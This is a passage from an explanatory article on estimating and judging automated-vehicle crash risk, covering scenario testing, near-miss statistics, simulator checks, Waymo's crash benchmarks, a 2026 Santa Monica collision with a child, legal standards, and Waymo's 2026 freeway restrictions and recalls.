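The figure is not directly comparable with r because it covers a whole route, including crashes caused by another driver's mistake. In one roundabout, Autoware was proceeding with the right of way when an aggressive driver merged into it. The figure also leaves out perception errors, because the simulator gave Autoware the true position of every vehicle. Autoware is research software, which the researchers say may not match a commercial system such as Waymo's, so its rate should not be used to estimate that of the robotaxis now in service.

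Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving on two competencies on the physical track, and it passed all ten test cases. They present this only as a demonstration of the method. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample of such cases, the result would be consistent with a failure probability of up to 26%.

The laps also revealed faults the researchers had not known to look for. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around an entering car and then froze. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it without needing to know how often it would occur.

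### The dispute over scenario testing

Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario testing lacks a statistical foundation. Engineers can divide a car's operating conditions into categories and test each one, but the procedure gives them no way to determine when they have tested enough or how much risk remains. Covering every category does not give a failure probability, and neither does finding many bugs, since the bugs could all be as rare as Adams's 5,000-year faults.

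Nor is scenario testing always better at finding the faults that matter. Zhao and colleagues compare it with random testing, which draws situations as often as they occur on the road. Suppose one fault causes a failure in 1 of every 10,000 situations, all of them in one of 100 categories. Engineers can run 10,000 tests, either at random or 100 in each category. Their formulas then give:

| Share of driving in the faulty category | Failures per test in that category | Chance that scenario testing misses the fault | Chance that random testing misses it |
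|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.003% | 37% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

Scenario testing, which tests every category equally, is almost certain to find a fault in a category that is rare on the road. If the faulty category is common, however, the method spends 99% of its effort on other categories and usually misses the fault.

Liu and colleagues defend scenario tests as a check on basic competence, because an average crash rate can hide a lack of it. In Part I they cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason not to test only strange cases, though it does not show that ordinary conditions are riskier, since cars spend most of their time in them. An assessor can also run a fixed set of tests before a car carries passengers and repeat them for each release.

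They also offer a method for assigning a confidence level to a pass. The method assumes that a car which passes one case will probably pass similar ones, though harder cases must be more alike for this to hold. The roundabout fault fits this assumption poorly, because Autoware froze only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. A grid of test cases could easily have included positions on either side of that one and missed the fault.

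Zhao and colleagues accept that scenario tests can support a failure rate if the engineers know how common each kind of situation is. That is hard to establish for everything a car might meet in a city, but much more realistic for one recurring scenario, because the fleet's logs already contain the encounters. An operator can group them by light, speed and angle of approach, test each group in simulation, and weight each result by that group's share of encounters. The objection is therefore weaker for a known school-bus problem than for a claim that the whole car is safe.

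### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses can help engineers find failures. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) describes Foresee, a program that searches crash-free simulations for moments when another road user came close to the car's path. It cuts out a short clip around each moment, slightly changes the other vehicle's model or steering, and reruns the clip. Foresee found 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor and 129% more than choosing moments at random. These figures compare search methods and do not estimate how often the failures would occur in traffic.

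Engineers can estimate a crash rate from near misses using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events at or beyond the edge of the available data. They need a measure of closeness that reaches a definite value in a crash. One such measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. It falls to zero in a collision.

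The engineers choose a threshold, say one second, and record how far each near miss falls below it. A gap of 0.7 seconds has an excess of 0.3, and a crash has an excess of 1. For a sufficiently strict threshold, the excesses in many kinds of data approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ describes how slowly the probability of large excesses falls as their size increases. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

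Suppose a fleet records 20,000 encounters with pedestrians, of which 400, or 2%, have a gap of less than a second, with an average excess of 0.2 seconds. The crash probability per encounter is 2% of the fitted probability that an excess reaches 1. With 400 near misses, the 95% interval for the shape is about ±0.1, so the data are compatible with all three of these curves:

| Shape ξ | Scale σ (seconds) | Estimated crash probability |
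|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.22 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1 in 7,400 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1 in 4,100 |

If the target is 1 in 10,000, the fleet meets it on only one of the three curves. The fivefold range is still narrower than counting crashes would give. Two crashes in the same 20,000 encounters would give an interval from about 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800, a thirtyfold range.

The improvement depends on near misses and crashes having the same causes. If a car brakes a little late for pedestrians, its gaps may shrink gradually from one second towards zero, and the curve can describe this. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not brake, and its earlier near misses may give no warning. Other near misses may be deliberate, such as passing close behind someone who is walking away, and including many of these could make the car look more dangerous than it is.

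The Autoware tests show that such data can be mixed. In 150 simulated runs with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, the car never hit anyone. In 140 of them it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path, but in six it moved into the space less than a second afterwards. A curve fitted to the long waits would predict those six poorly. Engineers would need to find out why the car behaved differently before combining the two groups, and then check whether the few known crashes had the same cause as the near misses.

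### Checking the simulator against the road

Liu and colleagues compared their simulated human traffic with police data before testing Autoware in the simulation. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, and real drivers in Michigan had 3.00. The rates agree partly because the researchers had adjusted the frequency of simulated human errors until the crash types matched real statistics. The comparison also covers traffic as a whole, so an operator with a school-bus problem would need to check that scenario separately.

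Zhao and colleagues give a worked example of such a check, with near misses as the failure. The car has 17 near misses in 500 encounters on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated encounters (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated encounters raises this to 91%, still too low. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and passes.

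The two estimates differ because of chance in the simulated sample, chance in the road sample, and the simulator's bias. More simulation runs reduce only the first. In the last step of the example, 50,000 runs on the improved simulator give an interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. The road estimate of 3.4% lies outside it, and the road data alone are compatible with values from about 2% to 5.4%. The simulation interval is correct for the simulator but far too narrow for the car. Zhao and colleagues say that combining the two kinds of evidence properly needs further work.

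This kind of check is almost useless for very rare failures. If the car crashes once in 10,000 encounters, there is a 95% chance that 500 road encounters will include no crash. Even a simulator in which the car could never crash would then match the road results perfectly. Operators should therefore compare mishandlings and near misses, which happen often enough to reveal a difference between the simulator and the road.

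Matching totals can also mislead because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the car may fail in different situations on the road and in simulation. The operator can test for this by recreating recorded encounters in simulation with the same software. Suppose the car mishandled 50 of 1,000 encounters on the road and 50 of the same 1,000 in simulation, but only 20 encounters were mishandled in both. Both estimates of f are 5%, yet the simulation failed to reproduce 30 of the 50 real failures.

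The effect of a mismatch on the estimate depends on what is wrong. In the school-bus example, the engineers assumed that a child steps out at dusk in 1 encounter in 1,000. If the logs show 3 in 1,000, the estimated crash probability triples to 3 in 10,000, and the engineers can make this correction by reweighting the existing runs. If the real car crashes in 20% of those encounters and the simulated car in 10%, the estimate is half what it should be. Reweighting can't fix that, so the engineers have to improve the simulator and repeat the runs.

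Popov and colleagues keep these two parts separate. Their model moves a car between the eight combinations of location, speed and braking in their recordings of human drivers, at the rates observed there, without simulating each manoeuvre in detail. Braking indicates a hazard, which the automated system may detect, overlook or detect late. In fast driving between intersections, an overlooked hazard lasts 0.8 seconds on average before the system notices it or has an accident. An operator could replace any of these figures with measurements from its own fleet, but it would have to measure hazards and perception failures under the same conditions, because heavy rain can increase both.

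## Deciding whether the rate allows deployment

Once an operator has estimated r, it needs a standard to judge the estimate against. It can consider how often human drivers crash on the same roads, how well they handle the same scenario, how severe the injuries from accidents are, who is injured, and what the accidents cost. A vehicle can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so the choice of standard often determines whether the rate allows deployment.

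### Human drivers on the same roads

The national crash rates used so far are only a rough benchmark for a robotaxi, which drives mainly on city streets. Waymo builds a closer benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties it serves. This benchmark covers only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo's rate and the benchmark both count crashed vehicles per million miles, regardless of fault.

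The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the area chosen. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A car with a rate of 3 per million miles would have 55% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 54% more in Phoenix.

The table converts Waymo's published rates for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 into crash counts. The intervals are exact Poisson limits on Waymo's count and treat the benchmark as known without error.

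| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo's own researchers developed most of this method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent, with an interval from 87% to 99%, and no crash type was significantly more common than among human drivers.

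In the newer data, Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end collisions therefore make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark, even though Waymo had only about half as many of them. A study of the mix of crash types, such as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), can cover every company that reports crashes, including those that do not publish their mileage, but it cannot show whether the total has gone up or down.

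The human benchmark includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, are never reported to police. Without it, the human rate would be 2.56 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. To match Waymo's rate, they would need to have injury crashes less than a fifth as often as the average driver.

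The age of the car explains little of the advantage, even though newer vehicles protect people better and can brake for an inattentive driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Bodily-injury claims for Waymo's vehicles were 92% lower than for human-driven vehicles in general and 90% lower than for recent human-driven models. Property-damage claims were 88% and 86% lower, respectively.

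Fewer people outside the company have tested these results. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* mentions analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support Waymo's claim. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as the benchmark, but had only about a million driverless Waymo miles. Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, had a higher driverless crash rate than Waymo in the same city, so one operator's record is not evidence that another is safe.

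Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objects that Waymo's mileage is a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). This objection is weak for injuries, because the precision of the comparison depends mostly on the number of crashes in the smaller group, and 183 crashes are plenty to establish a large reduction.

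The objection is much stronger for deaths. At the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's study, one would expect about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. A record of one death would be consistent with anything from 1% of that rate to nearly twice it. The bottom row of the table includes deaths, but its 95% reduction does not settle the matter. If all three crashes in that row had been fatal, Waymo would have roughly the human rate of fatal crashes. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to give a separate result for deaths.

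The comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo has driven too little on them. The totals combine every software release since the service began, so a worse new release would be slow to show up in them.

### The invented scenario, test by test

Suppose a fleet matches Waymo's record except in the invented scenario, which adds 20 accidents per million miles. If every accident counts, however minor, the fleet does worse than human drivers, because the scenario alone causes 2.8 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers have in total, even on the most lenient estimate of the human rate. If only injuries count, the result depends on how many of the scenario's accidents hurt someone.

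| Share of the scenario's accidents that injure someone | Injury crashes per million miles, whole fleet | Compared with human drivers (3.77) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.87 | 77% fewer |
| 5% | 1.67 | 56% fewer |
| 15.5% | 3.77 | Equal |
| 28%, as in police-reported human crashes | 6.27 | 66% more |

With the 1% share, the operator could truthfully advertise 77% fewer injury crashes while each of its cars averaged one accident a year in the same kind of situation.

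The margin is much smaller for serious injuries. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.01. If 1 in 100 of the scenario's accidents seriously injured someone, they would add 0.2 per million miles and erase Waymo's advantage. If about 1 in 1,800 were fatal, they would equal the human total for fatal crashes.

The threshold for "serious" can depend on who is hit. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* counts a simulated collision between vehicles as a serious-injury event if the predicted chance of serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 1.5% for a child on foot, because children are more likely to be badly hurt, and 10% for other pedestrians and for cyclists.

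Comparing the ADS with human drivers in the same scenario normally requires knowing how often humans crash there. In the invented example, the ADS crashes so often that the overall human rate is enough. Even if every human crash happened in this scenario, the ADS would have 2.8 times as many crashes there. If the scenario accounts for 1% of human crashes, the ADS has 280 times as many. Real cases are harder to judge. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, for example, Koopman disputes Waymo's claim to outperform human drivers around school buses.

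The next test is who bears the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends that a safety target consider whether vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, face more danger than before. Waymo's totals are good on this point, with 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with 93 expected of human drivers, and 9 involving cyclists, compared with 65.

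But "pedestrians" is a large group. Suppose Waymo's cars had also hit five children beside stopped school buses over the same distance, and human drivers would have hit one in twice that distance. Pedestrian injury crashes would rise to 12, still 87% below the benchmark, but children getting off buses would face ten times the risk they face from human drivers. An assessor would see this higher risk only by counting those children separately.

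The last test is cost. If the average accident costs 5,000 dollars, one accident per 50,000 miles costs 10 cents a mile. For a robotaxi that drives 50,000 miles a year, that is 5,000 dollars a year, or 20 million dollars for a fleet of 4,000. Accidents in a private car with the same software would also cost 10 cents a mile, but only about 1,080 dollars a year, because the car drives less.

These averages are sensitive to rare, expensive accidents. If 1 accident in 1,000 leads to a settlement of 10 million dollars, the average cost rises from 5,000 to 15,000 dollars, or 30 cents a mile. An operator that estimated the cost from its first 100 accidents would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such settlement.

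Cost is a sensible way to judge a scenario that causes only minor vehicle damage. The operator can compare the cost of a correction with what it would save, and an insurer can set a premium regardless of which situation causes the claims. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that the insurer Lemonade decided to cut rates by 50% for Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after examining the company's data. But the operator's costs omit harm that nobody claims for, and compensating an injured person does not mean that person agreed to the risk.

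### Whether a good average is enough

One argument for deployment is that it prevents injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. It also cites a RAND study in which deploying vehicles only slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

On this view, stopping the service also injures people. Suppose a fleet with Waymo's record suspends service for three months to correct one scenario, and human drivers cover the 50 million miles it would have driven. Those drivers would have about 155 more injury crashes than the fleet, 10 of them serious. The people hurt in those crashes would be no less hurt than a child at a bus stop, even though nobody can name them.

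Koopman holds that statistical safety is not enough for public acceptance and that people will apply the standard "better than a human driver" to each crash. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists considerations that a net comparison leaves out, including negligence, equity and the transfer of risk between groups. If robotaxis prevent injuries to car passengers at intersections but endanger children at bus stops, the children bear more risk for little benefit. Similarly, a human driver caught illegally passing a school bus could not use ten years without a crash as a defense.

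Koopman's case rests partly on a prediction that the first death clearly caused by a Waymo car would threaten the company's survival and perhaps the industry's. If he is right, even someone who cares only about total harm should worry about a single bad scenario, because the reaction to it could end a service that prevents many more injuries.

His side also has a good answer to the argument about suspending service, which is that the operator can often remove the hazard without stopping the whole fleet. Suppose a fleet of 4,000 vehicles drives 200 million miles a year and has 4,000 accidents in the invented scenario, 1% of which injure someone. The effect of excluding the scenario depends on how much other driving has to be excluded with it:

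| Driving the operator has to give up | Injury crashes avoided in the scenario | Extra injury crashes when human drivers cover those miles | Net effect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (4 million miles) | 40 | 12 | 28 fewer |
| 50% (100 million miles) | 40 | 310 | 270 more |

If the scenario is confined to 2% of the driving, such as streets near schools at certain hours, the average itself favours keeping the cars away. No trade-off between the total and the children remains, and an operator that defends the hazard by citing its overall record is comparing the wrong alternatives. (The table ignores any accidents that human drivers would have in the scenario, which are few by comparison.)

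If avoiding the scenario means giving up half the service, the two sides disagree. Someone who counts injuries would keep the service running while engineers work on a correction. Someone who thinks an operator must not knowingly endanger particular people would have to accept 310 injury crashes to avoid 40. That makes the case for stopping harder to make, though it would be stronger if the 40 crashes injured children and the 310 were mostly minor rear-end collisions.

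Waymo's published methods do not rely on the total alone. Waymo says its crash comparison is not meant to establish whether the cars are "safe enough". It leaves that to its safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. In its collision-avoidance tests, the ADS has to match a model human driver within each group of related scenarios, so that good results in one group can't compensate for bad results in another. The developers could not require this for every variation, because there are far too many. A group such as "pedestrians" could therefore include school-bus scenarios without giving them enough weight to change the result. The tests also cover only situations in which another road user does something surprising, and a child leaving a bus with its lights flashing should not be a surprise.

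### One collision in Santa Monica

Comparing an ADS with a human in a single event requires a model, because no human drove through that event. The result can depend heavily on the model's starting point, as a collision on 23 January 2026 shows.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), 2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, turned onto a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. A nine-year-old got out of the fifth vehicle and ran across the road between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She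 reported minor injuries.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child, whereas a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

The human figure appears to come from the same kind of model that Waymo uses in its collision-avoidance tests. The modelled driver is unimpaired and always watching the conflict, which no real driver can sustain. The model calculates a response time from how quickly the surprising event develops, based on data from real drivers. It then simulates braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and uses whichever works best.

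The comparison is sensitive to small differences in response time. As a rough calculation, suppose both cars start at 17 mph and brake in a straight line at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The human would hit the child at 14 mph instead of 6 by starting to brake only 0.3 seconds later. The claimed advantage is therefore plausible for a computer.

Koopman's objection concerns what happened before the child appeared. He thinks the right comparison is a "careful and competent" driver, who would have slowed down among double-parked cars and children at drop-off time. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains that this driver slows because a child might run out, while the always-attentive driver responds once a child does.

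The approach speed matters a great deal here. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. For the Waymo, that amount was:

17² − 6² = 253

The square root of 253 is 15.9, so the car would have stopped before reaching the child if it had been going slower than about 16 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, it would not have hit the child. For the modelled human, the amount is 17² − 14², or 93, and the square root is 9.6, so an ordinary attentive driver who had slowed to 9 mph would also have stopped in time, even without the computer's reactions.

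These figures use rounded speeds and assume that the child would have been in the same place. They don't show that a careful driver would have chosen 9 mph, or even 15. Before the NTSB published its facts, Koopman contrasted a careful driver with a robot that drives at the speed limit until a collision is imminent, but this car was already 8 mph below the limit. Investigators could measure how fast human drivers pass that queue on ordinary school mornings. If most of them drive at 20 mph, the Waymo was slower than most drivers there, though perhaps still too fast.

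In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened its own investigation into whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. That question cannot be answered with a model that begins when the child appears. The NTSB has said it is still determining the probable cause.

The collision cannot establish a rate either. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that it was the second contact between a Waymo and a child in federal records. A rate would also require a count of encounters, here the number of times Waymo's cars had passed schools at drop-off.

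### Legal tests and safety standards

US federal law doesn't set a crash rate that an ADS has to stay below. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer has to remedy a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. The test applies to the defect, so a good record in other situations doesn't excuse the manufacturer from remedying it.

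In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall over one scenario involving school buses, even though the company was reporting 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and the problem had injured nobody. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further query in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles.

Whether a risk is "unreasonable" is a judgement about how severe it is, how often it occurs and what it would take to remove it. One accident per vehicle per year from a single identifiable flaw would be very hard to call reasonable if people were being hurt, but NHTSA might not pursue the flaw at all if the accidents were scratches from parking posts. A recall does not by itself stop the cars from operating. State authorities can restrict where they drive, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

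The UN and British rules judge safety by comparison with a human driver instead of by whether the vehicle has a defect. Under the 2026 UN regulation on automated driving, an ADS should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The United States is not a party to the UN agreement under which countries approve vehicles by such regulations. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same phrase, "careful and competent", to describe the level of safety its principles must secure. The Act was designed to take effect in stages, and in 2025 the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

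A developer could read this standard as a crash rate or as a test applied to each event. *Collision Avoidance Testing* quotes an event-based example from ISO 34502, which says the ADS should prevent any accident that a model of a competent and careful driver could prevent. The invented scenario would almost certainly fail on either reading, because a careful driver does not have an accident in 1 of every 200 encounters with a situation that comes up four times a week. The Santa Monica case is less clear because it depends on whether the model includes the driver's choice of speed. As a crash rate, the standard has the same problem as a benchmark of sober drivers, since nobody records the mileage of careful and competent drivers.

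All of these rules allow some risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) distinguishes an absolute idea of safety, which allows no risk, from a relative one, which allows a sufficiently low risk. It warns that regulation based on the absolute idea could leave developers unsure of their legal position or keep the technology off the road completely. Using the relative idea means somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and to whom.

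Technical standards leave most of the decision to the developer but require the developer to justify it. ISO 21448 (2022), which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, requires developers to identify the scenarios known to be hazardous and evaluate each against acceptance criteria set in advance. If the risk is too high, they must improve the system or restrict its use, then evaluate it again. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) distinguishes "microscopic" risk, in a single scenario, from "macroscopic" risk, the average across society, and argues that developers must consider both.

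UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires the developer to make a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that it has reduced each identified hazard to an acceptable level. The developer must keep checking that argument against what happens on the road. The standard does not set a maximum accident rate. Both standards are voluntary in the United States unless a regulator or a contract requires them. In the invented scenario, a developer following UL 4600 would have to write down why one accident per vehicle per year is acceptable and what evidence shows that the rate will not get worse. An independent assessor could then check what share of accidents cause injury. At 20 accidents per million miles, that share has to stay below about 15% just to match human drivers.

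## Operating while the problem is unsolved

Even if an operator can justify keeping its vehicles in service, the vehicles will keep mishandling the scenario until engineers correct the software. In the invented example, each vehicle mishandles it ten times a year and has one accident. Until then, the operator can reduce accidents by lowering any term in r = n × f × c. Keeping the vehicles away from the scenario lowers n, having a person check their decisions lowers f, and driving more slowly lowers c.

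| Measure | Term it lowers | Accidents per vehicle-year | Cost per vehicle-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | – |
| Avoid the streets and hours with 90% of encounters | n, from 200 to 20 | 0.1 | 2,000 miles of service |
| Drive those streets at 20 mph instead of 30 | c, from 10% to about 5% in 90% of encounters | 0.57 | 33 extra hours on the road |
| Have the car ask a remote agent | f, from 5% to 2.4% | 0.47 | Up to 100 minutes of waiting |
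| Put a supervisor in the car | f, from 5% to 0.25% | 0.05 | A paid person in every car |
| Stop the service | n, from 200 to 0 | 0 | 50,000 miles of service |

Each row depends on an assumption about how well the measure works, and some of these assumptions are fragile.

### Avoiding places, hours and weather

An operator can narrow its ODD by place, hour or weather. Suppose the scenario is a stopped school bus, and streets near schools during bus hours account for 4% of the miles driven but 90% of the encounters. If the operator keeps its cars off those streets at those hours, each car loses 2,000 miles of service a year and n falls from 200 to 20, which is about 11 miles lost for each encounter avoided.

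The operator would have to give up many more miles to avoid each of the remaining 20 encounters. To reach one accident in 50 vehicle-years, the target used earlier, n has to fall to 4. If the 20 encounters are spread evenly over the other 48,000 miles, avoiding 16 of them would mean giving up 38,400 miles, or 2,400 miles for each. The operator would then have lost 81% of its service.

Weather limits also work only if the warning arrives in time. Waymo's flood limits did not keep its cars out of the water in Atlanta in May, when streets flooded before the official advisory. SFist (2026) reported that the company then suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather.

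Parking the whole fleet during a hazard loses little service if the hazard is confined to a few days a year. If ten stormy days a year contained nearly all of a city's flooded lanes, parking the fleet on those days would reduce annual service by 2.7%. School buses, however, run on about 180 days a year, so parking the fleet on every school day would reduce it by about half.

Public authorities can also limit exposure. California adopted new rules in April 2026, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Emergency officials can now send an operator an electronic request that directs its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

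### Driving more slowly

A slower car needs less room to stop. With a response time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car stops in about 19.5 metres from 30 mph and 10.2 metres from 20 mph. If a child is equally likely to appear at any distance ahead, the crash probability c is proportional to the stopping distance, so slowing from 30 to 20 mph reduces c from 10% to 5.2%.

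Slowing down on the streets near schools affects 90% of the encounters. The accident rate becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.52, or 0.57 per vehicle-year. The benefit is larger than the drop in r, because r counts accidents regardless of severity. A car that hits something at 20 mph without braking has 44% of the energy it would have at 30 mph.

The added driving time depends on how the car decides when to slow down. If it slows only for the last 200 metres before a bus it has recognised, 200 encounters add about 25 minutes of driving a year. But a car that fails to recognise the bus will not slow down for it, and those may be the encounters that end in a crash. If the operator instead sets a lower speed limit, based on location and time of day, for all 2,000 miles near schools, this adds 33 hours of driving a year, but the limit applies whether or not the car recognises the bus.

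On an open freeway, slowing down could be dangerous because a car at 30 mph in a 65 mph lane may be hit from behind. The operator therefore has stronger reasons there to keep its cars out of the scenario altogether.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo tried all three approaches on freeways in 2026. It had launched freeway rides in November 2025 (Parks, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*), and its trouble with construction began in Phoenix the following spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones.

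Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had put operational measures in place, including better awareness of closures. Parks describes this as a suspension of highway operations in Phoenix.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off an adjacent lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. SFist pointed out that nobody could take a Waymo to San Francisco's airport by freeway over the holiday weekend.

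The first restriction probably failed because Waymo based it too narrowly on the failures it had already seen. In Phoenix the cars had missed signs at ramps, and a list of planned closures could keep them away. In the Bay Area they crossed a line of cones from the next lane. It is unclear whether any list available to Waymo included those closures, but the restriction applied only in Phoenix, so it could not have helped in the Bay Area.

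An operator makes the same mistake when it defines a scenario too narrowly. If "a closed ramp in Phoenix" accounts for 30% of a fleet's encounters with freeway closures, avoiding those ramps lowers n by only 30%. Waymo's restriction in May covered the broader scenario, "the car's route leads into a closed freeway lane or ramp", by taking the cars off freeways.

Restrictions do take effect sooner than software fixes. Waymo restricted freeway driving one day after the Bay Area events and began installing the corrected software four weeks later, on 16 June. In the invented scenario, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles would have 77 accidents in those four weeks without restrictions, and about 8 if it avoided 90% of the encounters.

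### The June remedy

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo resumed freeway operations on 25 June, 37 days after the second restriction, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software.

The remedy acted on all three terms. Operational changes made it easier to identify planned construction zones and keep the cars out, which lowers n. The software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better and give them more priority over other hazards, which lowers f. The software also slowed the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and Waymo enabled more remote assistance for cars that had entered one. These last two changes can lower only c, because they take effect after the car has already mishandled the encounter.

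Most of these protections depend on the car recognising a construction zone. A car that fails to recognise one will not avoid it, slow down inside it or request help with it. Only the list of planned closures works without this recognition, and it doesn't cover unplanned work.

### The return to freeways and the California ban

The first event in Waymo's next freeway recall occurred no earlier than 1 October, about 14 weeks after the cars returned. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company listed eight closed-lane incidents that occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury.

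The DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit on 11 November, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The restriction became public on 17 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's reason, an "imminent hazard to public safety" from "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present.

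The DMV cited two incidents. Three Waymo cars had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective actions that followed the events in May. The scope of the earlier restriction is unclear, but the limits in force on 9 November did not keep three cars out of at least one closed lane.

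The incident on Interstate 280 shows how hard it is to find an effective restriction narrower than keeping the cars off freeways. Police officers can start a traffic break anywhere on a freeway, without cones or a permit. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past the break. Staying off the freeway would have prevented this encounter, but avoiding planned construction would not have.

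Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide. Its cars had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Service on surface streets continued, including in Los Angeles, where the company has more than 1,000 robotaxis.

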